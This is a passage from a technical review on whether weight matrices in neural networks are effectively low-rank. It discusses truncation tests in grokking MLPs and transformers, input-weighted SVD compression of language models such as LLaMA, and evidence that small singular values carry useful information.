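| 100,000 | 100% | 89 | 127 | 0.61 |

At step 12,500, when test accuracy had just passed 95%, the accuracy count was still about 110. Over the next 7,500 steps it fell to 65, while the median margin more than quadrupled and the output count did not fall. The drop in the accuracy count therefore doesn't by itself show that the network came to use only half of its available directions. The output count is 116 for an untrained network and 123 for a network trained on random labels.

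The later rise in the accuracy count, from 65 to 89, shows how poorly energy can predict function. Between steps 20,000 and 100,000 the 65 strongest directions grew by about half, while the other 63 barely changed. By the published averages, truncation to rank 65 kept about 81% of the energy at the earlier step and 89% at the later one. Accuracy after that truncation nevertheless fell from 99% to 58%. The squaring in the hidden units explains this. If a is the part of a unit's input that comes from the strong directions and b the part from the weak ones, the unit computes

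(a + b)² = a² + 2ab + b²

and deleting the weak directions removes 2ab as well as b². As a grows, so does the damage from deleting the same b. The output change due to 2ab nearly doubled, while the margin grew by only 30%.

The output count also has a weakness, because it depends on the threshold. Mehendale and Chopra calculate that leaving out one of the 48 frequencies in this MLP's solution would change its outputs by about 14%, so a 10% threshold rules out dropping even one. An MLP trained with cross-entropy is less constrained, since its outputs do not have to match fixed targets. Its output count was still about 120 when it grokked, but ended at 81 or 70, depending on the learning rate. With a 5% threshold, the same two networks needed 100 and 72 directions, so the difference between them grew from 11 to 28. Plotting output change against k avoids having to choose one threshold.

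In the transformer, the two counts agree. Mehendale and Chopra tested the embedding, the unembedding and the two MLP matrices, whose maximum ranks are between 97 and 128. Across these matrices, the output count was 27 to 53 at 3,000 steps before the network reached 95% test accuracy, 11 to 17 when it reached that accuracy, and 8 to 13 at the end of training. The accuracy counts at the end were also about 8 to 13, so large margins cannot explain the result. The agreement between the counts is much stronger evidence for low rank than the accuracy count alone.

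### Testing whether the top directions matter

To test whether the k strongest singular directions matter more than any other k, Mehendale and Chopra replaced each matrix with other truncations of the same rank. They kept its weakest singular directions, a random selection of singular directions, or the part of the matrix inside a random subspace. The table gives the test accuracy of the fully trained networks, with k equal to the accuracy count. Random guessing gives about 1%.

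| Matrix | k | Top | Bottom | Random singular directions | Random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, first layer | 89 | 99.3% | 28.3% | 31.3% | 22.7% |
| Transformer, MLP input | 13 | 99.8% | 5.5% | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| Transformer, MLP output | 9 | 99.9% | 5.5% | 4.4% | 8.0% |
| Transformer, embedding | 8 | 99.7% | 1.0% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Transformer, unembedding | 9 | 99.9% | 1.1% | 1.8% | 6.0% |

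Keeping only the weakest directions of either MLP matrix in the transformer gives 5.5% accuracy. This is roughly the accuracy without the MLP layer, because those directions transmit almost nothing. In the standalone MLP, the comparison between the top 89 directions and the bottom 89 is less clear because the two sets share 50 of the 128 directions. Keeping only the 39 directions outside the top 89 gives 0.15% accuracy.

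These controls match the rank but not the size of the error. The top-k truncation has the smallest possible error at its rank, so it would probably do best even if the network were equally sensitive to errors in every direction. A stricter control adds a random matrix with the same Frobenius norm as the discarded part to the original weights. If truncation harms the network's performance much less than this noise does, the deleted directions are less important than their size suggests.

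Mehendale and Chopra's results allow a rough version of this comparison for the standalone MLP at step 100,000. Truncating the first layer to rank 65 caused a relative error of about 32% and left an average accuracy of 58% over 15 networks. In a separate test on one of those networks, random noise of about 30% in both layers left an accuracy of 71%. The weak directions therefore seem at least as important, for their size, as random ones, although this compares an average with a result from a single network.

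Kalvakolanu controlled for size in a different way. Truncation also reduces the spectral norm of the product of the value and output matrices, and that alone might have made GPT-2's internal vectors more alike. Scaling the full-rank matrices down to the same norm lowered the effective rank of the vectors at one layer only from 3.16 to 3.12, while truncation lowered it to 2.93. Most of the change therefore came from deleting particular directions, at least on the few sentences tested.

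A network can also be sensitive to noise in directions that can be deleted without hurting its accuracy. Mehendale and Chopra added noise to the inputs of the standalone MLP's hidden units, either within the 89-dimensional subspace that preserves accuracy or within the 39 remaining dimensions. When the noise was 10% as long as the signal, accuracy stayed above 99.9% in both cases. At 30%, accuracy fell to 92% with noise in the retained subspace and to 71% with noise in the discarded one. The second layer's output still depends on the discarded directions, and the network does well without them only because their normal contribution is too small to change its answers. If an input produced a larger signal in those directions, deleting them could change the answer.

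### Comparisons with networks that did not generalise

To control for the architecture and weight decay, Mehendale and Chopra used seven transformers that memorised their training examples without generalising. The final output counts in these transformers were 23 to 38 for the embedding, 26 to 37 for the MLP input, 48 to 69 for the MLP output and 53 to 83 for the unembedding. In the networks that grokked, the average counts 3,000 steps after reaching 95% accuracy were about 9 for the embedding, 14 for the MLP input, and 9 for both the MLP output and the unembedding.

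Six of the seven had weaker weight decay, which could account for some of the gap. Comparing networks with the same decay at the same step removes that difference. At step 15,000, the 21 networks that had already grokked needed an average of 22 directions to hold 99% of the energy in the MLP input matrix. The eight that would grok later needed 67, and the one that never grokked needed 81. All of them had needed about 74 at step 5,000, so weight decay by itself had not produced the low rank by that stage of training.

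The same comparison shows that one low-rank result is unrelated to generalising. The query matrix of the four heads has 99% of its energy in four directions in every network, including all seven that only memorised. The network gives its answer at the last position, which always contains the equals sign, so each head needs only one query vector. Without these controls, it would have been easy to mistake rank 4 for a finding about how the network adds.

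Nor does a low final rank mean that the network could have learned with low-rank matrices from the start. Mehendale and Chopra tested this by writing a matrix as a product AB and limiting the inner dimension to r throughout training. Factoring a matrix changes how it learns even without a limit on rank, so they also trained a factorised control with r = 128. For the transformer's MLP input matrix, the results were:

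| Version | Runs that grokked | Average step at which they did |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary matrix | 5 of 5 | 10,500 |
| Factorised, r = 128 | 5 of 5 | 14,100 |
| Factorised, r = 32 | 5 of 5 | 14,350 |
| Factorised, r = 24 | 4 of 5 | 16,312 |
| Factorised, r = 16 | 3 of 5 | 16,417 |
| Factorised, r = 8 | 1 of 5 | 12,500 |

The finished network needs about 13 directions of this matrix, but limiting the matrix to 16, 24 or 32 directions did not make the network generalise sooner. Limiting the embedding was worse, with only 5 of 20 runs grokking. Four of those five had r = 24 and only one had the looser limit of r = 32, which suggests that five runs per setting are too few to rank the limits.

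The standalone MLP shows why the factorised control is necessary. The ordinary version took about 12,500 steps to grok, the factorised version without a rank limit took 1,667, and the factorised version with r = 64 took 2,450. The speed-up therefore came from factorisation, and the rank limit reduced it. Without the control, the fivefold difference between the ordinary and r = 64 versions could be mistaken for an effect of low rank. Mehendale and Chopra conclude that the fall in rank accompanies generalisation but does not cause it. The timing in the transformer supports this, since the effective rank of the MLP input matrix fell fastest about 900 steps after test accuracy reached 95%.

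### Truncating one matrix or all of them

Mehendale and Chopra truncated one matrix at a time, which tests whether the otherwise unchanged network can work with a rank-k version of that matrix. Truncating every matrix together, as Yongzhong Xu did with the weight changes in the trunk, tests whether a low-rank network can do the task. A network can fail this joint test even if it passes the test for each matrix separately. Suppose truncating either of two matrices reduces the margin on some input from 5 to 2. Each truncation alone leaves the answer correct, but if the two effects add, truncating both lowers the margin to −1 and makes the answer wrong. The same can happen when two heads copy the same information and the network needs only one of them.

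Two linear layers in a row show how errors combine. If truncation removes E₁ from W₁ and E₂ from W₂, the total error is

W₂W₁ − (W₂ − E₂)(W₁ − E₁) = E₂W₁ + W₂E₁ − E₂E₁

The first two terms are the errors from truncating each matrix alone. These errors add up if they point the same way and partly cancel if they point in opposite directions. The squared lengths of unrelated errors add. If 24 truncations each change the final output by 5%, the combined change is about 24% when the errors are unrelated and 120% when they are all aligned.

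The third term matters when both truncations remove the same information. If W₂ stops reading exactly the directions that W₁ stops writing, all three terms are equal, and truncating both matrices causes no more error than truncating one. Something close to this may happen in Mehendale and Chopra's transformer, where the main directions that attention writes to and the MLP reads from nearly coincide, with an average cosine of 0.92 compared with 0.25 for random subspaces. If so, truncating both should cause little more error than truncating either alone, but they did not test this.

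In a deep network, the effect on the loss depends on similar interactions. Let δ_l be the error in layer l's weights, written as one long vector, and let H_lm contain the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights of layers l and m. At the end of training the first derivatives are close to zero, so for small errors the loss rises by approximately

½ Σ_l δ_lᵀ H_ll δ_l + Σ_(l<m) δ_lᵀ H_lm δ_m

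Single-matrix tests measure the terms in the first sum. The second sum appears only in a joint test and can be positive or negative. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) describes a theorem by Malinovskii and colleagues that drops the second sum. The theorem also treats all directions within a layer as equally important, so each layer contributes a constant times its squared relative error. These assumptions are more plausible for rounding weights to slightly lower precision than for truncation, which often causes relative errors of 30% or more.

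Experiments on language models usually find that errors build up across layers. Thoma, Groezinger and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing SVD-based LLM Compression via Layer-Wise Error Model Search*, measured the damage from compressing each block of two models separately, then from compressing the blocks cumulatively, from last to first. The cumulative damage exceeded the sum of the separate measurements, by a wide margin in Llama 3.2-3B and a smaller one in Qwen3-4B. Their method weights the matrix before the SVD to reflect its inputs and its effect on the loss, so the gap may differ in size for plain truncation.

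The same study gives a reason not to use one energy cutoff for every matrix. When Thoma and colleagues reduced the linear layers of Llama 3 8B to 60% of their parameters, compressing every matrix equally gave a perplexity of 34.0, compared with 6.1 for the original model. Perplexity was 65.7 when they chose the ranks to minimise the total share of weighted energy discarded, and 27.6 when they set the ranks by how much compressing each matrix changed the model's outputs. Giving extra protection to early blocks, whose errors pass through more of the network, lowered it further to 16.1. They measured the changes in output with KL divergence because perplexity was too noisy to rank the matrices reliably.

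In *SAES-SVD*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how truncation error builds up through the layers of a Llama model. Each truncation was the best possible one for the inputs its layer received. The cosine similarity between the compressed and original outputs still fell from 0.97 in the early layers to 0.79 in the late ones, an angle of about 38 degrees. Each layer received inputs that earlier truncations had already altered.

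Large errors can also cancel. In *EvoPress* (Sieberling, Kuznedelev and colleagues, 2024), removing several attention and MLP layers from Llama 3 8B raised its perplexity from 5.5 to 188, but removing further layers as well lowered it to 24. Deleting a whole layer is a much cruder change than truncation, but the result shows that damage need not increase with the number of changes. Testing matrices one by one would miss combinations whose errors cancel.

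Kalvakolanu's September 2026 paper on SVD compression truncates all the attention matrices in every layer at once and has no single-matrix runs for comparison, so it does not show how large these interactions are. Its statement that errors compound across layers comes from earlier work on compression.

Truncating one matrix alone is a sufficient test for an explanation that leaves out part of only that matrix. An explanation that simplifies several matrices needs a joint test that truncates them all together, at the ranks the explanation uses. Tests of the individual matrices can supply starting values of k, and comparing their output changes with the joint one shows whether the errors add up or cancel.

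### What a functional test should report

At a minimum, the results should include:

- the matrix and its preprocessing, the training step, and whether any other matrices were truncated in the same run;
- the test inputs, and whether the network saw them during training;
- accuracy or loss for each k, including k = 0 and full rank;
- relative output change, total variation or the share of changed answers for each k, along with the original network's median margin;
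- the results for random directions at equal rank and for random noise with the same Frobenius norm as the discarded part;
- the same counts for an untrained network and, where possible, one that trained for as long without learning the task;
- the number of separately trained networks and the spread of results among them;
- for any claim about more than one matrix, the result of truncating them together.

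## How the inputs change the error

Plain truncation treats all input directions as equally likely. But a network applies W only to its activations, the vectors it computes as it runs, and these usually lie mostly along a few directions. A small error in one of those directions can therefore damage the output more than a large error in a direction where the activations rarely lie. Taking the inputs into account when truncating makes a large difference in language models, but the result then depends on which inputs the researcher measured.

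### The input-weighted error

If Ŵ replaces W, the output for an input x changes by (W − Ŵ)x. The squared length of this change is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of (W − Ŵ)xxᵀ(W − Ŵ)ᵀ. Only xxᵀ depends on the input, so averaging over the inputs gives

mean squared output error = tr[(W − Ŵ)C(W − Ŵ)ᵀ] = ‖(W − Ŵ)C^(1/2)‖²_F

where C, the second-moment matrix, is the average of xxᵀ, and C^(1/2) is the symmetric matrix whose square is C. The root-mean-square output error is therefore the Frobenius norm of (W − Ŵ)C^(1/2). If the inputs have no preferred direction, C is a multiple of the identity and this is the ordinary Frobenius error times a constant. The mean squared length of the original output, or output energy, is ‖WC^(1/2)‖²_F.

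For example, let W be the diagonal matrix with entries 10 and 1, and let its two inputs vary independently around zero with standard deviations of 0.1 and 5. The first output then has a standard deviation of 10 × 0.1 = 1 and the second 1 × 5 = 5, so the output energy is 1 + 25 = 26. The two possible choices at rank 1 compare as follows:

| | Keep the 10 | Keep the 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Energy of W kept | 99% | 1% |
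| Relative error in W | 10% | 99.5% |
| Output energy kept | 3.8% | 96.2% |
| Relative output error | 98% | 20% |

Plain truncation keeps the 10 and loses almost the whole output.

The best rank-k matrix Ŵ for given inputs is the SVD of WC^(1/2), truncated to rank k and then multiplied by C^(−1/2) to undo the weighting. Sinha and Fleuret (2026) prove in *AA-SVD* that this is optimal. Multiplying by an invertible matrix does not change the rank, so finding Ŵ means finding the rank-k matrix ŴC^(1/2) closest to WC^(1/2). The truncated SVD is that matrix, by the Eckart-Young-Mirsky theorem. The squared output error is the sum of the squares of the discarded singular values of WC^(1/2).

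There is a simpler way to write the result. If the columns of U_k are the first k output directions of WC^(1/2), then

Ŵ = U_k U_kᵀ W

These output directions are the eigenvectors of WCWᵀ, the second-moment matrix of the outputs. The best truncation therefore projects the layer's outputs onto the k directions in which they are largest on average. This is principal component analysis of the outputs without subtracting their mean, and it does not require inverting C.

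That helps in practice, because C may not be invertible. Many methods replace C^(1/2) with the Cholesky factor of C, a triangular matrix that gives C when multiplied by its transpose. Both give the same Ŵ in exact arithmetic. But *Swift-SVD* (2026) reports that the Cholesky decomposition often fails when the sample inputs are short texts of varying length, and uses an eigenvalue decomposition instead.

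C includes the mean input μ, so a large μ can take up one of the k directions, as it can in an uncentred matrix. To avoid this, one can subtract μ from the inputs, use their covariance matrix for C, and add Wμ to the layer's bias.

Input weighting also removes some of the arbitrariness in the singular values. Folding the normalisation gains into W removes them from C, so the singular values of WC^(1/2) stay the same. A QK matrix B takes two inputs, x and y, so the weighting goes on both sides. If x and y are independent, the mean squared error in the attention score is ‖C_x^(1/2)(B − B̂)C_y^(1/2)‖²_F.

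The drawback is that the input directions are generally no longer perpendicular after the weighting is undone, although the output directions still are (*SVD-Surgeon*, 2026).

### Full-rank matrices that act as low-rank

The rank of WC^(1/2) cannot exceed the rank of C. If W is a 1,000-by-1,000 rotation, all its singular values are 1, so truncating it to rank 20 keeps 2% of its energy. But if the inputs lie in a 20-dimensional subspace, some rank-20 matrix reproduces every output exactly.

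Any other matrix would act as low-rank on those inputs, so the result is not evidence of what W learned. A useful control is to replace W with a random matrix of the same shape, keep C fixed, and count the directions again. The count for W is evidence about W itself only if it is well below the count for the random matrix.

Garg, Koguchi and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Utilized Rank of Subspaces of Learning in Neural Networks*, measured this effect in image classifiers. For each layer, they found the main directions of the inputs and of the outputs, then projected W onto both sets. They searched for the smallest sets for which each projection lowered validation accuracy by no more than about 0.1 percentage points. The utilized rank is the number of directions in the smaller set. They then split each layer into two factors of that rank and fine-tuned the network.

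The table shows the results on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The ranks are percentages of the maximum, averaged over layers.

| Network | Rank of W | Utilized rank | Original accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 94% | 35% | 80.9% | 80.7% |
| ViT-L/16 | 81% | 20% | 79.5% | 79.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 99% | 60% | 80.1% | 79.4% |
| WideResNet-101 | 99% | 33% | 82.3% | 81.7% |

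In one late layer of a VGG11 trained on CIFAR-10, the utilized rank was 23 out of 512. In another layer, keeping about 200 of 1,024 input directions, which held 80% of the input energy, did not reduce accuracy, even though the projected weights were far from the originals.

The fall from 94% to 35% overstates the effect of the inputs, because the two columns use different criteria. Garg and colleagues define the rank of W as the number of directions that hold 99.99% of its energy, which allows a relative error of only 1%. The utilized rank depends on accuracy, a criterion that usually allows much more error. Searching for the smallest plain truncations with the same accuracy tolerance would separate the effect of the inputs from that of the criterion.

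The utilized rank depends heavily on the tolerance. For ViT-B/16, reducing the tolerance to 0.01 points raised the utilized rank from 35% to 58%, and increasing it to 0.5 points lowered the rank to 22.5%. Losses from separate layers can also add up. With two projections in each of about 50 layers, a tolerance of 0.1 points per projection allows a total loss of about 10 points, which fine-tuning then has to recover. Because the final accuracy is measured after fine-tuning, it does not show that the original network works at the utilized rank.

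Utilized rank also varies with the training data. In VGG19 it was 32% for CIFAR-10 and 51% for CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories instead of 10. In a ViT-B/16 pretrained on other images, it fell from 69% to 57% after the whole network was fine-tuned on ImageNet. These networks differ in their weights as well as their activations, so the comparisons don't show which of the two changed the rank.

At the same rank, truncating WC^(1/2) always gives an output error on the measured inputs that is equal to or smaller than the error from the two projections. The error from the projections can be larger because they keep a dimension for an input direction with a large spread even if W maps that direction to zero.

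### Input-weighted truncation of language models

Compression researchers adopted input weighting because plain truncation severely degraded their models. *ASVD* (2023), short for activation-aware SVD, was an early method for language models. It multiplies each column of W by the average absolute value of the matching input coordinate, truncates the SVD of the scaled matrix, and then undoes the scaling. This accounts for differences in size between input coordinates but ignores correlations between them.

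Suppose W is diagonal with entries 1.1 and 1, and its two inputs have equal spread and a correlation of 0.98. The scaling multiplies both columns by the same number, so the truncation keeps only the first coordinate, and the relative output error is 67%. Weighting by the full matrix C instead keeps a direction that combines the two coordinates, which reduces the error to 10%.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) weighted the error by the full C in *SVD-LLM*, as the compression method DRONE had done in 2021. They estimated C from 256 passages of WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and compared the methods on LLaMA-7B. The original model's perplexity on WikiText-2 was 5.68.

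| Parameters removed | Plain SVD | ASVD | Full weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20,061 | 11.1 | 7.9 |
| 40% | 52,489 | 1,407 | 13.7 |
| 60% | 105,474 | 57,057 | 66.6 |

Guessing uniformly among the 32,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary would give a perplexity of 32,000, so plain truncation left almost nothing of the model's ability. The cuts are larger than the first column suggests, because a truncated matrix is stored as two factors. Removing 20% of a square matrix's parameters therefore means deleting 60% of its singular directions.

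Plain truncation raised perplexity much less in larger models of the same family. With 20% of the parameters removed, perplexity was 946 for the 13-billion-parameter model, 54 for the 30-billion one and 11.3 for the 65-billion one. Full weighting gave between 5.6 and 6.6 for all three. The failure of plain truncation in a 7-billion-parameter model is therefore a poor predictor of its effect on a much larger one.

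Later methods also consider what happens to the output of the truncated layer. Kalle, Ouerfelli and colleagues (2026), in *Complete-SVD*, estimate a matrix G that measures how strongly each direction of a layer's output affects the model's final scores. If J is the matrix of derivatives of those scores with respect to the layer's output, G is the average of JᵀJ. For small errors, and treating J as independent of x, the mean squared change in the scores is

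‖G^(1/2)(W − Ŵ)C^(1/2)‖²_F

The best truncation then comes from truncating the SVD of G^(1/2)WC^(1/2) and undoing both weightings. The singular values of this weighted matrix stay the same under any invertible change of coordinates in the layer's input or output, provided the neighbouring layers are adjusted to compensate, so they avoid the arbitrary dependence on coordinates that makes the spectrum of a single factor such as W_Q unreliable.

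Kalle and colleagues tested each weighting separately on Llama 2-7B, whose original perplexity on WikiText-2 is 5.47:

| Weighting | 20% of parameters removed | 40% removed |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain SVD) | 19,438 | 44,495 |
| Outputs only | 21.8 | 290 |
| Inputs only | 8.5 | 17.3 |
| Inputs and outputs | 7.5 | 13.3 |

Most of the improvement comes from the inputs. The same matrices can look impossible or fairly easy to truncate depending on which directions the method keeps, so a functional test that tries only the plain W_k can wrongly reject a claim of low rank. The weighting also has to come before the truncation because, as *Frozen Cores Need Task Signal* (2026) explains, reweighting a truncated matrix cannot restore the directions already removed.

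Truncating earlier layers changes the inputs to later ones. Sinha and Fleuret compared three ways of handling this in LLaMA-7B with 40% of the parameters removed. Perplexity was 13.1 when they matched each truncated layer's outputs to the original layer's outputs with both receiving the original inputs, 14.9 when both received the changed inputs, and 12.2 when the truncated layer received the changed inputs and the original layer received the original ones. The third method suits a joint test best because it lets each layer correct some of the earlier errors.

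They also briefly retrained each block to reproduce its original output. With 20% of the parameters removed, this lowered the perplexity of a model truncated without input weighting from about 20,000 to 7.35, close to the 6.89 reached with both input weighting and retraining. Retraining can therefore produce a working low-rank matrix even when truncation alone makes the model unusable, so a good score after retraining is no evidence that the original matrix was effectively low-rank.

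### The cost of fitting to the inputs

A truncation weighted by C is optimal only for inputs like those used to estimate C. In the earlier 2-by-2 example, the weighted truncation keeps the 1 and deletes the 10. If new inputs have standard deviations of 5 and 0.1 instead of 0.1 and 5, this truncation loses more than 99.99% of the output energy, while plain truncation loses almost none.

Language models show the same effect. *FLRC* (2025) tests SVD-LLM on Llama-3.2-3B with 20% of the parameters removed, estimating C from either WikiText-2 or C4, a large collection of web pages. The original model's perplexity was 7.8 on WikiText-2 and 11.3 on C4.

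| Text used to estimate C | Perplexity on WikiText-2 | Perplexity on C4 |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 | 27.0 | 120.9 |
| C4 | 117.7 | 53.8 |

When C is estimated from WikiText-2, the model's perplexity on WikiText-2 is less than a quarter of its perplexity on ordinary web pages. Wang and colleagues had found that the choice of text mattered much less in the older LLaMA-7B, where it changed their results by at most 13%.

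The source of the sample text can affect the error much more than the amount of text. When Kalle and colleagues cut their sample from 256 passages to 32, the perplexity of compressed Llama 2-7B rose only from 7.53 to 7.61. Switching the source from WikiText-2 to C4 raised it from 7.5 to 9.9.

A closer fit to the sample can also make the truncation worse on other text. Kalle and colleagues compared their method, which counts changes to all the final scores equally, with a version that weights the changes by the probabilities the model predicts on the sample text. When they removed 10% of the parameters of Llama 3 8B, the weighted version did slightly better on WikiText-2, the source of the sample, with a perplexity of 8.3 instead of 8.7. It did worse on newspaper text, with a perplexity of 27.1 instead of 23.0.

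*Different Prompts, Different Ranks* (Zhu, Mi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much each direction of the input-weighted SVD of one attention output matrix in LLaMA-7B mattered for WikiText-2 and for MathQA, a set of mathematics questions. The strongest directions mattered for both, but the importance of the weaker ones depended heavily on the dataset. Truncation removes the weaker directions, so a cutoff that is harmless for one task can be damaging for another.

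Even within one dataset, an average can hide how much the error varies between passages. When Zhu and colleagues divided WikiText-2 into passages of 2,048 tokens, the compressed model's perplexity rose by a similar amount on most of them but far more on a few that the original model predicted well. A test should therefore report the increase on the worst passages as well as the mean.

### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

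*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) had already described a version of this problem in much smaller models. It studied two-layer transformers trained on sequences of balanced brackets, with 20 bracket types nested up to 10 deep. To predict a closing bracket, the model has to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket. The first layer appeared to compute the nesting depth at each position, and the second used that depth to attend to the matching bracket.

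One study collected the second layer's keys and queries on 1,000 training sequences, computed the SVD of them together, and projected each one onto the directions with the largest singular values. With only four of the 32 dimensions, the simplified model matched nearly 100% of the original's predictions on patterns of opening and closing brackets that had appeared in training with other bracket types. On unfamiliar patterns, the original model was still almost perfect, but the simplified one often disagreed with it.

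The simplified model's errors suggest what the projection removed. One of the strongest directions encoded whether the depth was odd or even. The simplified attention usually chose a position at the wrong depth, but one that was correctly odd or even. That was enough for the familiar structures, which all came from sentences of at most 30 brackets, but not for sentences that required the exact depth.

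Friedman and colleagues suggest that the sample used for the SVD may have lacked the features needed for new inputs, or that those features may have been present but too weak to make the cutoff. One of their controls favours the second explanation for unfamiliar structures. Nearly all the new sentences they drew from the training distribution had structures that were absent from the training set, and the simplified model did about as badly on them as on long sentences chosen for their unfamiliar structure. So the projection could fail on ordinary test data of the kind used to fit it, and the familiar sentences were too easy to reveal this. The sample contained no examples of nesting deeper than 10, so the first explanation remains plausible there.

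Friedman and colleagues then repeated the test on code. They trained four-layer transformers to predict the next character in Java functions with brackets nested up to three deep, and simplified one attention head at a time. Agreement with the original model was lower on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, but it was not visibly lower on Java functions with deeper nesting. They suggest that code offers other clues to the right bracket.

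The gap was largest for words that had appeared earlier in the function. Cutting the keys and queries of one head from 64 dimensions to 16 lowered agreement on these words to 75% in Java and to as low as 61% in the unfamiliar languages. This head seemed to work as an induction head, so it needed precise attention to find the earlier word.

Friedman and colleagues truncated activations rather than weights, but the two are closely related here because keys and queries are linear functions of the layer's input. Projecting them with a matrix P has the same effect as replacing W_K with PW_K and W_Q with PW_Q. These products have the same form as the optimal input-weighted truncation, U_kU_kᵀW, except that both matrices share one set of directions. The warning therefore applies directly to input-weighted truncation.

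It applies less directly to plain truncation, which uses no sample inputs to choose its directions. But testing the truncated network still requires inputs, and those can be too easy. Friedman and colleagues saw this with a simplification that used no data, in which each position attended only to its highest-scoring key. It matched the original model on every test except deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate. A simplified model can therefore misrepresent a network by performing better or worse than it.

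The models were small, and each test simplified only one part of a network. Later work has mostly repeated the warning without repeating the experiment. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that a simplified stand-in can contain mechanisms that the original model lacks. The compression results are closer to a test at scale, because truncated versions of models with billions of parameters failed on text unlike the sample. However, those results measure perplexity and do not check a proposed mechanism.

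*Position* (2026), a paper on how to study trained networks, recommends testing an explanation on inputs where the proposed mechanism should still work but simpler shortcuts fail. For the bracket model, these inputs would be new structures at depths that occurred in training, with many positions that have the right parity but the wrong depth.

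## What the small singular values contain

Small singular values can hold useful information, although people who truncate a weight matrix often treat them as noise. *VeFA* (2025), which presents a method for fine-tuning pretrained models, is one example. In three older models, including GPT-2 medium, about two-thirds of the singular directions held more than 99% of the energy, and *VeFA* argues that the rest are too sensitive to chance variation in training to encode anything stable. *SMoA* draws the opposite conclusion, because removing small singular values can raise a model's perplexity. *VeFA*'s argument is strongest for individual singular vectors, which mix easily when their singular values are close together, but a group of unstable vectors can still hold information jointly.

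"Noise" can also mean either that training did not produce the deleted part or that the network does not need it. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) separate these meanings with an experiment in *Small Singular Values Matter*. They trained two image classifiers on CIFAR-10, keeping the first two layers of one frozen at their random initial values. They then deleted singular values from the first two layers of each network until 80% of their sum was gone. The fully trained network's accuracy fell from 53.5% to 50%, while the partly frozen network's fell from 46% to chance. Training had not changed the frozen layers, but the later layers had learned to rely on their exact outputs.

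### A truncation that raised accuracy

The best-known evidence that the small singular values are harmful comes from a 2023 paper by Sharma and colleagues on layer-selective rank reduction (LASER). Their main example was GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, tested on CounterFact, a set of questions about facts such as a person's native language. Truncating one MLP matrix raised accuracy from 13.3% to 24.1% without retraining. The gain was largest for facts that appeared rarely in the training data.

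They found the matrix by searching. A candidate consisted of a layer, one of the two MLP matrices in that layer, and the share of the rank to keep, for which they list seven values from 90% down to 1%. For GPT-J's 28 layers, that makes 392 candidates. They chose the candidate with the highest accuracy on 20% of the questions and measured its accuracy on the other 80%, so the reported gains are not an artefact of picking the luckiest result. The search ran separately for each dataset, and the winners for GPT-J differed:

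| Dataset | Layer (0 to 27) | Rank kept | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 27 | 1% | 13.1% | 24.0% |
| Fact checking (FEVER) | 24 | 1% | 50.2% | 56.2% |
| Profession from a biography | 18 | 1% | 75.6% | 82.1% |
| Gender from a biography | 14 | 1% | 70.9% | 97.5% |
| TruthfulQA | 7 | 80% | 54.9% | 55.6% |
| HotPotQA | 27 | 10% | 19.6% | 19.5% |

For CounterFact, keeping 1% of the full rank of 4,096 leaves about 40 directions, although a caption in the paper gives the remaining rank as 4. Across three models and eight datasets, accuracy rose in 22 of the 24 cases. The loss got worse in six, including GPT-J on the gender task, where its accuracy rose the most.

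Sharma and colleagues attribute the gains to denoising. On the questions that truncation corrected, the original GPT-J had mostly answered with common words such as "the" or "of". When they kept only the weak directions of the matrix, those with small singular values, the model gave either common words or a wrong answer of the right type, such as another language. They suggest that the strong and weak directions produce conflicting answers, and that the model outputs a common word when both are present.

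A simpler possibility, which they did not test, is that the weak directions raise the probability of common words in general. That would help on ordinary text, where the next word is often a common one, and hurt on CounterFact, where it never is. Results on the Pile, the text GPT-J was trained on, fit this explanation: truncating MLP input matrices raised perplexity from 4.8 to 5.0. The deleted directions were therefore useful for the task the model had learned, even though they hurt performance on CounterFact.

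None of this shows that the matrix is effectively low-rank. If W_k could replace W, the network would give roughly the same answers, but accuracy nearly doubled, so many answers must have changed. The matrices' effective rank was also far above the rank the search kept. Two of the paper's controls make the singular directions look even less special. Removing the layer sometimes gave better accuracy than leaving the matrix intact, though truncating the matrix did better, so part of the gain can come from weakening the layer by any means. Setting the smallest individual weights to zero, without any SVD, produced a similar improvement on CounterFact.

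### Harm from deleting the smallest tenth

A year earlier, Hsu, Hua and colleagues (2022), in *Language model compression with weighted low-rank factorization*, had found the opposite. They took BERT, an early transformer with 12 layers, and fine-tuned it to rate how similar two sentences are. They sorted the singular values of every layer into ten equal groups, deleted one group from all layers at once, and recorded the drop in the model's score:

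| Group deleted | Average singular value | Drop, plain SVD | Drop, weighted SVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (largest) | 2.67 | 25.4% | 24.1% |
| 2 | 1.93 | 6.7% | 6.1% |
| 5 | 1.18 | 1.1% | 0.8% |
| 8 | 0.67 | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| 9 | 0.52 | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 10 (smallest) | 0.35 | 4.9% | 0.2% |

With plain SVD, the damage from deleting a group of singular values shrinks steadily over the first nine groups, as expected, then jumps for the last. Judging by the average singular values, the last group holds less than 1% of the energy and the second about 19%, yet deleting the last did almost three-quarters as much harm as deleting the second. The same jump appeared on most of the eight language tasks Hsu and colleagues tested. Raising the rank could even lower performance. On sentence similarity, keeping 30% of the directions gave a clearly lower score than keeping 20%.

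The last column shows that a different choice of directions avoids the problem. Before the SVD, Hsu and colleagues multiplied the weights attached to each input coordinate by a number that reflects how strongly those weights affect the loss. They estimated this number from squared gradients, a simple form of Fisher information. After this weighting, deleting the last group reduced performance by only 0.2%, although the error in the matrix was often larger than with plain truncation. The information lost in plain truncation was therefore concentrated in input coordinates that a simple rescaling could protect.

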